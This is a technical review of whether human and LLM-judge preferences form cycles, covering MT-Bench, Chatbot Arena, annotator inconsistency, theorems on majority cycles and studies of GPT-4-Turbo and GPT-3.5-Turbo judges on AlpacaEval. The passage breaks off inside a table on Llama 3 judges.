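MT-Bench is a set of 80 two-turn questions for testing chat models. Its human votes come closest to the design needed to count cycles, because people compared six models on the same questions. Six models make 15 pairs, so the full set has 15 × 80 × 2 = 2,400 cells, where a cell is one pair of answers to one turn of one question. The 3,355 human votes cover 1,814 of these cells, with an average of 1.85 votes each, and leave 586 empty.

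Each turn of each question has 20 possible triples of models, or 3,200 in all. If the empty cells are scattered at random, about 43% of the triples (nearly 1,400) are complete, which is enough to estimate how often single votes form a cycle. An analyst would have to decide how to treat ties and would often be combining votes from different people. The analyst would also need to compare the result with a noise baseline, since even a judge with one fixed score per answer can produce cycles in 22% of triples. The six models range from GPT-4 to the much weaker LLaMA-13B, so many of the triples should produce few cycles.

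The votes cannot show whether a cycle would recur if the same comparisons were repeated. With two votes in a cell, the estimated choice probability can only be 0, 0.5 or 1. These values are too coarse to usefully test an individual question for weak, moderate or strong stochastic transitivity, or for the triangle inequality that Regenwetter and colleagues applied to gambles.

Pooling the votes across questions gives about 224 votes for each pair of models, with a standard error of 3.3 percentage points for an evenly matched pair. An analyst could then test whether the six models form a cycle overall. But this would be a different finding, because the items compared would be models and each vote would concern a different question.

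### Cycles between models in Chatbot Arena

Arena's data allow only this second kind of test. Visitors can ask anything they like, according to *Chatbot Arena* (2024), the platform's own paper, so each prompt normally gets one vote on one pair of answers. In the period that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) covers, 18.7% of votes were ties and 17.0% were for the option "both are bad", so more than a third did not name a winner.

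Researchers have found cycles among models in these votes. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) applied several voting methods to 33,000 Arena conversations involving 20 models. One method placed gpt4all-13b-snoozy, RWKV-4-Raven-14B and chatglm, three early open models, on the same level because they formed a cycle, while other methods ranked them in order. Twenty models make 190 pairs, so the average pair had about 174 votes, including ties. With that many votes, the standard error for an evenly matched pair is at least 3.8 percentage points, so the majority in a close pair could easily favor the wrong model.

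Gharat, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback*, checked Arena win rates for four tasks against the formal conditions.

| Arena task | Weak | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | holds | holds | fails |
| Search | holds | fails | fails |
| Vision | fails | fails | fails |
| Text-to-image | fails | fails | fails |

Three models form a cycle in the vision data. Gemini 2.0 Flash wins most votes against Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Pro wins most votes against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet wins most votes against Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each of the four tasks still has one model that beats every other, so the cycles do not affect first place.

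These verdicts come from comparing the observed win rates directly with the definitions, and some margins are tiny. In the text-to-image data, which cover eight models lettered A to H, model C beats B in 51% of votes, B beats D in 52%, and D beats C in 52%. A 52% win rate is two standard errors from an even split only with 2,500 votes on that pair, and a 51% win rate needs 10,000. If the three models were equal, the majority votes would still form a cycle a quarter of the time, however many votes people cast. With four equal models, the chance of at least one cycle is 62.5%. Eight models make 56 triples, so a cycle among several close competitors is weak evidence of anything beyond noise.

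The failures of the strong form are equally unsurprising. Model A beats D in 63% of votes and D beats C in 52%, so the strong form requires A to beat C in at least 63%, but A beats C in only 60%. Sampling error could explain the gap, and so could the tendency for similar options to be easier to compare, as in the example of the bicycles and the pony.

A real cycle between models could also have several causes. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the Arena data do not identify voters and that one person may have cast several votes. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) objects that Arena's Bradley–Terry ranking treats all votes as if they came from one average person, and describes two quite different groups of users whose pairwise results would be identical.

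Pooling votes across different kinds of prompts can also create a cycle, as pooling across voters does in Condorcet's example. Suppose everyone ranks three models A > B > C on coding, B > C > A on writing and C > A > B on translation. If the three kinds of prompt are equally common, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A in the pooled votes, although no person has cyclic preferences on any single prompt. Arena votes alone cannot distinguish these sources of cycles, because hardly any prompt has votes on all three pairs of models.

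### Departures from Bradley–Terry without cycles

A better test than counting close majorities is to ask whether a model that allows cycles predicts new votes more accurately. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, did this with 1.8 million Arena votes on 129 models. They first looked for a departure from Bradley–Terry that involves no cycles. Their formula multiplies the score gap between two models by a factor k, which depends on how closely the models are related:

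log-odds of i over j = k × (s_i − s_j)

Unrelated pairs have k = 1, and under Bradley–Terry all other pairs would too. With ties excluded, the estimated k was 1.37 for versions of one model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same lab. Including ties lowers the estimate for versions to about 1.2. Values above 1 mean that votes between related models are more one-sided than their scores imply. For example, Llama 3 70B beats Llama 3 8B in 64.7% of 7,797 decisive votes, while their results against other models imply 60.3%.

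This pattern breaks strong stochastic transitivity. Suppose an unrelated model X scores 0.1 below Llama 3 8B. The formula gives Llama 3 8B a 52.5% chance of beating X and Llama 3 70B a 62.7% chance, but strong stochastic transitivity would require at least 64.7% for Llama 3 70B.

The weak form of transitivity still holds, because multiplying a score gap by a positive number never changes which model is ahead. The largest departure that Bakshi and colleagues measured therefore creates no cycles. The moderate form also holds. If A scores above B and B above C, the gap from A to C is the sum of the other two gaps. The smaller of those is at most half the gap from A to C, so it remains smaller than that gap even when multiplied by 1.37.

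They then compared plain Bradley–Terry with statistical models that can represent cycles or other irregular results, using log loss, which measures how badly a model predicts each vote. Plain Bradley–Terry has a log loss of about 1.05 per vote. The more flexible models, including one that allows cyclic win rates, lowered this by at most 0.0002 and did worse on pairs of language models that were not in their training data.

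This is good evidence against large or widespread cycles between models, but it is little evidence for or against cycles with narrow margins. If each of three models beat the next in a loop with 52% of the votes, knowing this would reduce the log loss on those pairs by only about 0.0008 per vote and barely change the average over all pairs. Even among the 2,650 pairs with at least 50 decisive votes, the average pair has about 430, which is too few to tell 52% from 50%.

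The other human datasets give some support for the effect of similarity. In OpenAI's summarisation comparisons, votes between two summaries from the same model had a factor of 1.17, although the effect was unclear in the training portion alone. In MultiPref, the factor was 1.47 for different sizes and 1.11 for other models from one lab, but the dataset has too few such pairs to be conclusive.

PRISM suggests one reason for the pattern. When people scored several answers at once, their scores for two versions of the same model tended to be unusually high or low together, with a correlation of 0.50, against 0.14 for unrelated models. Random errors that two answers share cancel out when someone compares them, which makes the better one easier to identify. He and Natenzon showed that correlated errors of this kind can violate the strong form while preserving the moderate one.

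### Missing counts for single prompts

Searches found no count of cycles in human votes on responses to the same prompt, either in these datasets or in similar ones. Several papers still treat such cycles as established. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) states that human preferences are often intransitive, citing earlier work but giving no rate, and describes a process for correcting or down-weighting labels that form cycles. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) says that no curated dataset of intransitive human preferences exists.

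*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) built four artificial "cyclic preference" test sets, of 216 to 363 examples each, from UltraFeedback, a collection of responses that GPT-4 had scored on honesty, helpfulness and other criteria. The method compares responses A and B on one criterion, B and C on another, and so on, and keeps the sets whose results form a loop. The test sets are useful for checking whether a reward model can represent a cycle, but they are not evidence that people's preferences are cyclic, because no person chose between the responses and the criterion changes from one comparison to the next.

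### How consistent annotators are across similar prompts

Nobody seems to have counted these cycles, but there is evidence on the related question of whether annotators give stable answers at all. In *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for cases where the same person had scored similar material more than once. They used PRISM, in which people scored models' answers, and PluriHarms, in which 100 people scored how harmful various prompts were. Both datasets used 100-point scales.

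Ghafouri and colleagues used a language model to convert each prompt into a vector and paired prompts whose vectors were close. They called a pair inconsistent if the same annotator's two scores differed by at least 15 points, about one standard deviation of the changes in an annotator's scores.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum similarity of the prompts | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Similar pairs scored by the same person | 683 | 673 |
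| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rate per annotator | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average difference over all pairs | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

Ghafouri and colleagues take the median rates to mean that inconsistency is routine for a typical annotator. However, the PRISM median depends heavily on people with few pairs, whose individual rates are unreliable. If half of the annotators were inconsistent on at least 56.4% of their pairs but the overall rate was only 19.9%, those annotators supplied at most 35% of the pairs. The average difference of 23.7 points is also hard to reconcile with the other figures. Four fifths of the pairs differ by less than 15 points, so the others would have to differ by almost 59 points on average to produce it. Yet the average difference was only 35 points in the 44 inconsistent cases where both the prompt and the answer were identical.

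In one of those 44 cases, a person scored the same exchange, a user's "Hello" and a friendly greeting in reply, at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that 25 of the 44 cases reflected no real opinion and 14 reflected opinions formed on the spot. They selected all 44 because the scores differed, so these cases do not show how often people change their scores for identical material.

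The PluriHarms rate comes from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, one prompt is more harmful than the other, so a large difference in scores may be correct. The other three pairs give a cleaner measure because their prompts have equivalent meanings. People scored both prompts in one of these three pairs 281 times, and the scores differed by more than 15 points in 29% of cases and by more than 30 points in 17%. One person scored two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor at 100 and 0.

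Annotators with below-median inconsistency also rated prompts as 13.2 points more harmful, on average, than the rest did. Excluding the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the results in one direction rather than averaging out, but they leave open whether filtering annotators would produce better reward models. Part of the link between consistency and higher harm ratings could come from the scale itself, since someone who scores almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

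These inconsistencies are not preference cycles, because a cycle requires three items and three choices between them, and these are repeated scores for roughly one item. An annotator whose scores all drop by 20 points one day is inconsistent by this measure but may still rank the answers to every prompt in the same order. Conversely, an annotator with a fixed cyclic preference would make the same three choices every time and pass any test of stability.

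Random error in a person's scores makes cycles more likely. Suppose a person's true scores for three answers are fixed and spaced 5 points apart, and the person compares each pair separately, with a normally distributed error in the difference that has a standard deviation of 15 points. The person then chooses the better of two neighbouring answers 63% of the time and the best over the worst 75% of the time, so single votes would form a cycle in about 20% of triples. The instability that Ghafouri and colleagues report is large enough to produce many cycles among close answers without any cyclic preferences.

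### The theorem that cycles are nearly certain

Theoretical work on language-model training has focused on cycles that arise from pooling several people's rankings. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) cites a real example, which Kurrild-Klitgaard reported in 2001 from a survey of Danish voters. Ranked ballots cannot show whether an individual has cyclic preferences, for the same reason that InstructGPT's rankings cannot. Neither can two datasets that researchers often use to test ranking methods, one of people's rankings of sushi and one of their ratings of jokes.

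If three people each rank A, B and C at random, their majority preferences form a cycle 5.6% of the time. Each person has six possible rankings, which gives 216 combinations. A cycle occurs only if the three rankings are ABC, BCA and CAB, or ACB, CBA and BAC. Each set can be assigned to the three people in six ways, so 12 of the 216 combinations produce a cycle. In a simulation where Liu and colleagues varied the shares of a population holding each of the six rankings, about 6% of the mixtures were cyclic.

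Their main theorem concerns what happens as the number of responses grows. It assumes that

- at least three annotators take part, and their number stays fixed;
- every annotator has a strict ranking of all n responses, so no individual has a cycle;
- the annotators draw their rankings independently from the same distribution, in which either all rankings are equally likely or better responses tend to come higher;
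- the responses' strengths stay within fixed limits as their number grows.

Under these conditions,

P(the majority has at least one cycle) ≥ 1 − c₁e^(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The probability therefore approaches 1 exponentially fast. Since no set of scores can match majorities that form a cycle, Liu and colleagues conclude that reward models will almost certainly fail to capture human preferences fully.

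The probability rises because larger sets contain more triples that could form a cycle. If three annotators rank responses at random, each group of three responses has a 5.6% chance of forming a cycle, and groups that share no responses are independent. Nine responses can be divided into three such groups, so the chance of at least one cycle is at least 16%. With 30 responses it is at least 43%, and with 300 it is at least 99.7%. The theorem therefore describes the per-set rate, since the per-triple rate stays at 5.6% however many responses there are.

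Real responses also differ in quality, which makes cycles rarer. The theorem's second distribution, the Luce model, gives each response a positive weight. An annotator ranks the responses by repeatedly picking one of those remaining, with probability proportional to its weight. If three responses have weights 4, 2 and 1, the chance that three annotators produce a cycle is 2.5%, compared with 5.6% with equal weights.

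Under the Luce model, an annotator ranks response i above response j with probability λ_i / (λ_i + λ_j), where λ is a response's weight. This is the Bradley–Terry formula, with the logarithm of the weight as the score, so the annotators' population fits a one-score reward model perfectly and has no majority cycles. The cycles in the theorem appear because a small panel is an imperfect sample of that population. With weights of 4, 2 and 1, they would disappear as the panel grew. The theorem therefore shows that the majority verdicts of a few annotators are likely to contain a cycle somewhere in a long list of responses, not that the wider population's preferences are cyclic.

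None of the datasets in the first table has several people ranking dozens of responses to the same prompt, as in the theorem's setting. In InstructGPT's procedure, one person ranks at most nine responses, and a single ranking cannot produce a cycle. HH-RLHF has two responses per prompt, and Arena has one vote per prompt. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that annotators typically rank only a few responses, and they describe their results as asymptotic limits.

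In *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, the same five researchers ask why reward models work well despite such results. For prompts with three or more responses, Xiao and colleagues assume that each pair of responses gets exactly one vote, since a second would double the cost. They let different people vote on different pairs, and they allow cycles. They cite InstructGPT, with its four to nine responses per prompt, as a case where cycles could arise, and say they know of no requirement that annotators give a strict ranking. But in the passage they quote, annotators rank the responses, which would prevent cycles unless developers split the pairs between people.

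Under their assumption, a reward model recovers the right order whenever the votes contain one. When every pair has the same number of votes, fitting a Bradley–Terry model orders the responses by their total share of wins. With one vote per pair, the order depends only on the number of wins, so a response that beats all the others comes first. If the votes on three responses form a cycle, each response has one win, so all three get the same reward.

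With several votes per pair, the reward model can rank the wrong response first even when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats B with 51% of the votes, A beats C with 51%, and B beats C with 99%. A has a majority against both rivals, but the reward model ranks B first because B's vote shares add up to 1.48 (0.49 + 0.99) and A's add up to 1.02 (0.51 + 0.51). Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the votes on each pair with a single majority verdict before training, which would rank A first.

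Their guarantee applies to the recorded votes, which may differ from what the annotators would choose on average. If people voted by flipping coins, 75% of triples would still look transitive, and a reward model would reproduce the order in those triples just as faithfully.

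## GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo as judges on AlpacaEval

Human annotators rarely judge all three pairs among three responses, but an LLM judge can do so for hundreds of prompts at low cost. One of the most detailed counts of intransitive preferences uses AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions ranging from requests for information to coding problems. AlpacaEval ranks language models by how strongly a judge prefers their responses to those of one baseline model, GPT-4-Turbo. This ranking assumes transitivity, meaning that a model that does better than another against the baseline would also beat it in a direct comparison.

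Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested that assumption by comparing 20 models with each other as well as with the baseline. Their judges were GPT-4-Turbo and the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, both since superseded. They read the probabilities the judge assigned to the labels of the two responses, so each call gave a score such as 0.8 rather than just a winner. They showed every pair in both orders, made two calls per order at temperature 0 (the setting that minimises randomness), and averaged the four scores.

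For the main test, they chose four triples of models with different gaps in quality, measured by AlpacaEval win rates.

| Gaps | Models and win rates | GPT-4-Turbo violations | GPT-3.5-Turbo violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, wide | GPT-4o (51.3%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Mistral-7B (14.7%) | 3.98% | 21.37% |
| Wide, narrow | GPT-4o (51.3%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6%) | 5.96% | 22.48% |
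| Narrow, wide | Yi-34B (29.7%), Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Mistral-7B (14.7%) | 3.98% | 22.86% |
| Narrow, narrow | Qwen1.5-72B (26.5%), Claude 3 Sonnet (25.6%), GPT-4 (22.1%) | 8.45% | 20.87% |

### Most of the violations are not cycles

The percentages in the table are shares of the 805 instructions, so they resemble per-triple rates. They include more than cycles, because Xu and colleagues treat any average score from 0.475 to 0.525 as a tie. Three pairs with three possible outcomes each give 27 patterns, of which 13 fit a ranking that allows ties and 14 count as violations. Only two of the violations are cycles. The other 12 involve ties, such as A beating B and B beating C while A ties with C. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues name circular chains and contradictions among ties as separate forms of inconsistency.

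(The appendix that lists the 14 patterns appears to misprint two of them. One is A losing to B, B beating C and A beating C, which is just the ranking B, A, C. The calculation cannot have used that line, because this ranking should be common among three similar models, yet the violation rate without the tie rule never reached 3%.)

A judge that gives each response one fixed score can still produce violations that involve ties. If a Bradley–Terry judge prefers A to B with probability 0.52 and B to C with probability 0.52, it prefers A to C with probability 0.54. The first two results count as ties and the third as a win, so the triple is classed as non-transitive even though the judge fits the one-score model exactly.

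Xu and colleagues also report violation rates without the tie rule. In the order of the table, these were 0.25%, 1.24%, 0.99% and 2.86% for GPT-4-Turbo, and 1.12%, 0.25%, 1.86% and 1.99% for GPT-3.5-Turbo. Every cycle among clear wins is still a cycle without the tie rule, so these figures are upper limits on how many of the original violations were cycles. At least nine tenths of GPT-3.5-Turbo's original violations therefore involved ties, as did at least two thirds of GPT-4-Turbo's for the three closest models.

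### A soft measure of deviation

The second statistic uses the size of the scores. It predicts each pair's score from the other two under the Bradley–Terry model and measures how far the observed score is from the prediction. For A and B, the prediction is

log-odds of A over B = log-odds of A over C − log-odds of B over C

The distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. The statistic is its average over the three pairs. The table shows the calculation, using natural logarithms, for the judge from the background section whose probabilities were 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

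| Pair | Observed | Predicted from the other two | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.80 | 0.39 | 0.090 |
| B over C | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.094 |
| A over C | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.065 |

The average is 0.083. This judge's preferences contain no cycle but violate moderate and strong transitivity, so a measure that detects these violations seems useful.

However, the statistic also penalises confident judges that are perfectly transitive. Suppose a judge picks A over B, B over C and A over C with probability 0.99 each, which satisfies strong stochastic transitivity. Because A and B do equally well against C, the formula predicts that they are evenly matched, but the judge picks A over B 99% of the time. The average deviation is 0.13, higher than for the judge that violates the moderate form. The statistic therefore measures distance from Bradley–Terry rather than degree of intransitivity.

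GPT-4-Turbo's average deviation ranged from 0.112 for the triple with two wide gaps to 0.143 for the triple with two narrow ones. GPT-3.5-Turbo's was between 0.259 and 0.265 for all four triples. As written, the formula computes the divergence for each call and then averages, instead of computing it from the averaged scores, so position bias can raise the deviation. If a judge gives 0.95 to whichever response comes first, and the prompts show A before B, B before C and A before C, all three scores are 0.95. The deviation is then large even though the judge has no preference among the responses.

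### The effect of quality gaps

GPT-4-Turbo violated transitivity on 32 instructions when both gaps were wide and on 68 when both were narrow. This difference of 4.5 percentage points is more than three standard errors. Xu and colleagues repeated the calculation on all 6,840 ordered triples of the 20 models, and both statistics were highest where the models were closest in quality.

The effect of quality gaps is not evidence of cyclic preferences, because noise would produce the same pattern. Even a judge with a fixed score for each response would form more cycles among responses of similar quality if its choices were noisy. Comparing such responses also produces more preference scores near 0.5, and so more ties.

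The effect is less clear for other judges and prompts. GPT-4o-mini, which ranked above GPT-4-Turbo on Chatbot Arena, had violation rates between 3.35% and 3.98% on the same four AlpacaEval triples, and the rates did not increase for the closest models. Xu and colleagues also sampled 200 prompts from Arena-Hard-Auto, a set of difficult prompts from Chatbot Arena, and chose new triples with the same kinds of gaps.

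| Gaps | GPT-4-Turbo | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-3.5-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, wide | 2.0% | 1.0% | 17.0% |
| Wide, narrow | 3.0% | 1.5% | 17.5% |
| Narrow, wide | 2.5% | 5.5% | 24.5% |
| Narrow, narrow | 5.0% | 5.0% | 28.0% |

Xu and colleagues conclude that stronger judges are more transitive. The large gap between GPT-3.5-Turbo and the other two judges supports this, but the comparison between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o-mini is inconclusive. With 200 prompts, each percentage point is only two prompts, and GPT-4o-mini had the higher rate in one of the four rows.

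Many prompts can also have cycles even when the violation rate per triple is low. In *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, Gupta and Kumar found that judges of text summaries had average violation rates of 0.8% to 4.1%, yet 33% to 67% of the documents had at least one cycle.

### GPT-3.5-Turbo and the coin-flip baseline

GPT-3.5-Turbo's AlpacaEval rates of 21% to 23% look close to the 25% that a coin-flipping judge produces. But the 25% baseline assumes that every comparison has a winner. If a judge guesses at random and a share t of its comparisons are ties, the expected violation rate is

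(1 − t)³/4 + 3t(1 − t)²/2 + 3t²(1 − t)

The three terms cover triples with no ties, one tie and two ties. The rate is 25% with no ties, about 50% when 30% of comparisons are ties, and 59% when 50% are. It then falls to 26% when 90% are ties. So a rate of 22% could come from a judge that guesses and almost always ties, or from one with a weak but consistent ordering.

The comparison is fairer when every pair of responses has a winner, so the next table gives violation rates without the tie rule. It also covers a repeat of the test in which Xu and colleagues showed the two responses in a random order instead of averaging both orders. The random-order rates are calculated from their counts.

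| Gaps | GPT-4-Turbo, random order | GPT-4-Turbo, both orders | GPT-3.5-Turbo, random order | GPT-3.5-Turbo, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide, wide | 5% | 0.25% | 20% | 1.12% |
| Wide, narrow | 7% | 1.24% | 19% | 0.25% |
| Narrow, wide | 7% | 0.99% | 19% | 1.86% |
| Narrow, narrow | 9% | 2.86% | 19% | 1.99% |

With each pair of responses shown in a random order, GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences formed cycles on 19% to 20% of instructions, slightly below the 25% expected from coin flips. Averaging its judgments over both orders reduced this to at most 2%. A judge with no consistent ranking of the responses would have stayed near 25%.

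### How position bias creates cycles

A simple model explains both results. Suppose a judge gives each response a fixed score but adds a bonus b to the log-odds of choosing whichever response comes first. If A's score is d higher than B's, the log-odds of choosing A are d + b when A comes first and d − b when it comes second.

When b is much larger than d, the judge nearly always picks the first response. Randomizing the order then makes each comparison a coin flip, and about a quarter of triples form cycles. But the average of the two probabilities is above 0.5 whenever d is positive, however large the bonus is, so averaging both orders recovers the judge's ordering and removes every cycle that the bonus caused.

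The tie rule brings some of the violations back. For example, if the bonus is 3 and the scores put A ahead of B and B ahead of C by 0.3 each, the averaged scores are 0.514 for A over B, 0.514 for B over C and 0.528 for A over C. The first two count as ties and the third as a win, which is a violation. Strong position bias pushes the averages towards 0.5, where such violations are common.

This is probably why Xu and colleagues found that, with the tie rule, showing both orders reduced GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44% but slightly increased GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Without the tie rule, showing both orders removed roughly 70% to 95% of GPT-4-Turbo's cycles and at least 90% of GPT-3.5-Turbo's. Position bias therefore accounts for most of these judges' cycles in a single random order, though some of the reduction may come from averaging more calls, which also reduces noise.

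Xu and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-Turbo's averaged preferences are transitive because other fixed biases dominate, such as a preference for longer responses. That would fit the model above, since length gives each response a single score. A judge with a low cycle rate may therefore not be ranking responses by quality.

### Instructions judged the same way in both orders

To separate position bias from other causes, Xu and colleagues called an instruction consistent if the judge favoured the same response in both orders for all three pairs, and ambiguous otherwise. About 96% of instructions were ambiguous for GPT-3.5-Turbo, and 56% to 73% were for GPT-4-Turbo. Nearly all transitivity violations were on ambiguous instructions. For GPT-4-Turbo, the violation rate also rose with the total change in score when the responses swapped places.

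These two results are weaker evidence about position bias than the random-order experiment. A small bias can reverse a close comparison but not a lopsided one, so the ambiguous group contains most of the close comparisons. Close comparisons would produce more cycles and ties even if the judge had no position bias. *ELSPR*, a later study that found higher rates of non-transitivity on AlpacaEval, likewise attributes it largely to pairs in which neither response is clearly better.

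Some violations remained in GPT-4-Turbo's consistent group. Xu and colleagues infer from these that position bias is not the only cause and that the judge's own criteria are non-transitive. They suggest that its preferences may work like rock-paper-scissors when responses are of similar quality.

The evidence for this is about two cases among the roughly 1,140 consistent instructions that the four triples gave for GPT-4-Turbo. The counts imply one violation for the triple with a wide and then a narrow gap, one for the triple with two narrow gaps, and none for the other two.

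Random error could easily produce two cycles in 1,140. If a judge guessed at random, independently in each order, it would favour the same response twice for half of all pairs, and for all three pairs in one instruction out of eight. A quarter of those consistent instructions would be cycles. GPT-4-Turbo is far from guessing, but a small amount of randomness on close comparisons would be enough to produce two.

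Two calls per order are too few to rule this out. Because they repeat the same prompt at temperature 0, they show how much the judge's answers vary between identical calls, but not whether a cycle would survive a change in wording. Showing that the judge's criteria are cyclic would require repeating the same three comparisons many times with varied prompts and testing the results against models of transitive choice. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025), in *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, tested ten versions of Llama against such models, using choice experiments designed for people.

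### Checklists, reasoning and ties

Xu and colleagues also tried six prompts with GPT-4-Turbo on the three closest models. Some prompts included a checklist of yes-or-no questions that GPT-4-Turbo had written for each instruction. Others used chain-of-thought, where the judge explains its reasoning before giving a verdict, and two of these also allowed ties. The numbers in the table are counts of instructions out of 805.

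| Prompt | Consistent instructions | Violations with the tie rule | Of these, in consistent instructions | Violations without the tie rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 217 | 68 | 1 | 23 |
| Checklist | 227 | 64 | 0 | 23 |
| Chain-of-thought | 301 | 153 | 1 | 47 |
| Chain-of-thought, checklist | 268 | 177 | 5 | 52 |
| Chain-of-thought, ties allowed | 210 | 144 | 5 | 92 |
| Chain-of-thought, checklist, ties allowed | 181 | 193 | 10 | 139 |

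Xu and colleagues report that the checklist slightly reduced violations, from 68 to 64, and they see this as support for the idea that the judge's own criteria are non-transitive. But that difference is well within chance, and violations did not fall without the tie rule. When they combined the checklist with chain-of-thought, violations increased.

More surprisingly, chain-of-thought made the judge more consistent across the two orders, with 301 consistent instructions instead of 217, but more than doubled the violations. A likely reason is that after writing an argument for one response, the judge puts nearly all its probability on that response, so each call works like a single vote instead of a graded score. An even split of the four votes averages 0.5 and counts as a tie, while the majority in a three-to-one split may be wrong by chance. Both would increase violations even if the judge's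 criteria were transitive.

When the judge can declare ties, the last column also counts violations involving ties, so the 92 and 139 violations there are not comparable with the figures above them. The ten violations among 181 consistent instructions are the highest share in the table, but the counts do not separate cycles from contradictions among ties.

### No cycles between models

Averaging the scores over all 805 instructions gives a win rate for each pair of models. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, Xu and colleagues found no cycle among the 20 models. Pooling different instructions therefore did not create a cycle here, unlike in the example of coding, writing and translation.

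One cycle appeared when each comparison used a single judge call with the responses in random order. Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B with a win rate of 52%, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus with a rate that rounds to 50%, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B with 51%. With 805 instructions, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of up to 1.8 percentage points, so the three models are statistically indistinguishable and the cycle is not significant.

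Xu and colleagues still find a subtle violation in the soft scores of three models. GPT-4-Turbo, which is also the judge, scores 0.50 against GPT-4o, and GPT-4o scores 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus. From these scores, Bradley–Terry predicts 0.68 for GPT-4-Turbo against Claude 3 Opus, but the observed score is 0.72.

Whether this breaks strong stochastic transitivity depends on how the 0.50 was rounded. If GPT-4-Turbo is slightly ahead of GPT-4o, it must score at least 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus, and its 0.72 meets the condition. If GPT-4o is slightly ahead, it must score at least 0.72, and its 0.68 is too low. An exact tie also breaks the condition, because both requirements apply.

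A second triple in the full set of win rates violates the strong form if GPT-4-Turbo is ahead of GPT-4o. In that case, the strong form requires GPT-4-Turbo to score at least as high as GPT-4o against Llama 3 70B, but it scores 0.67 and GPT-4o scores 0.68. One of the two triples therefore violates the strong form whichever model is ahead. But this shortfall of 0.01 is smaller than the sampling error, and the other triple's shortfall of 0.04 is less than two standard errors if the two win rates are treated as independent. Both triples satisfy the moderate form.

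### Rankings and the choice of baseline

These small differences can change a ranking. With Llama 3 70B as the baseline, GPT-4o ranks above GPT-4-Turbo, but with Claude 3 Opus as the baseline, the order reverses. Xu and colleagues produced 20 rankings, using each model as the baseline in turn. Only four of the 20 models kept the same position in every ranking. On average, two rankings agreed on the positions of 61% of the models.

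Xu and colleagues conclude that rankings with a fixed baseline are unreliable. The rankings are unstable, but intransitivity is not necessarily the cause. Many neighbouring models differ by only one or two percentage points, which is about the size of the sampling error, and each swap between neighbours changes two positions. With 805 instructions, a perfectly transitive judge would also produce unstable rankings, and Xu and colleagues do not estimate how unstable.

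Their alternative is to compare every model with every other in a round-robin tournament and fit a Bradley–Terry model to all the results. They compared the resulting ranking with Chatbot Arena's style-adjusted ranking, which is based on human votes. One of their two measures of agreement, Kendall's correlation, can be converted into the number of model pairs, out of 190 for twenty models, that two rankings put in opposite orders.

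| Method | Kendall correlation with Arena | Pairs in the opposite order |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, one baseline | 63.2% | 35 |
| Round-robin | 68.4% | 30 |
| AlpacaEval, adjusted for length | 82.1% | 17 |
| Round-robin, adjusted for length | 86.3% | 13 |

The round-robin corrects four or five pairs, while adjusting for the judge's preference for long responses corrects 17 or 18. The judge's preference for length therefore distorts the ranking much more than dependence on a baseline does. The round-robin also uses ten times as many comparisons, so part of its advantage may come from lower sampling error.

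To reduce the number of comparisons, Xu and colleagues designed a tournament that compares each new model mainly with opponents of similar strength. Adding a model to a leaderboard of 20 takes about five opponents instead of 20, and the agreement with Arena is nearly identical. If cycles between models were common, the choice of opponents should have mattered more.

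## UltraFeedback, MT-Bench and Nectar re-judged by language models

GPT-3.5-Turbo's violation rate on AlpacaEval fell from over 20% to under 2% when Xu and colleagues dropped their tie rule. In three other studies from 2025, which tested LLM judges on different datasets, the rates also depend heavily on how the researchers asked for verdicts and combined the answers.

### Why the published labels contain no cycles

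UltraFeedback and Nectar are large collections of language-model responses that GPT-4 has already judged. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, each scored separately for instruction following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness. Ranking the responses by their scores on one criterion, or by the average of all four, cannot produce a cycle.

Nectar has 183,000 prompts with seven responses each. For each prompt, its developers asked GPT-4 to compare all 21 pairs of responses and then combine the results into one ranking, breaking ties at random. The final ranking cannot contain cycles, even if the 21 comparisons did. A researcher looking for cycles in either dataset has to ignore the published labels and have a judge compare the pairs again.

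### Llama 3 judges on UltraFeedback

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested for intransitivity on UltraFeedback with two Llama 3 models as judges. They recorded a violation of transitivity when the judge preferred A to B and B to C but did not prefer A to C. They varied the order of the responses to limit position bias.

| Judge | Overall preference | Instruction following only |
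|---|---|---|
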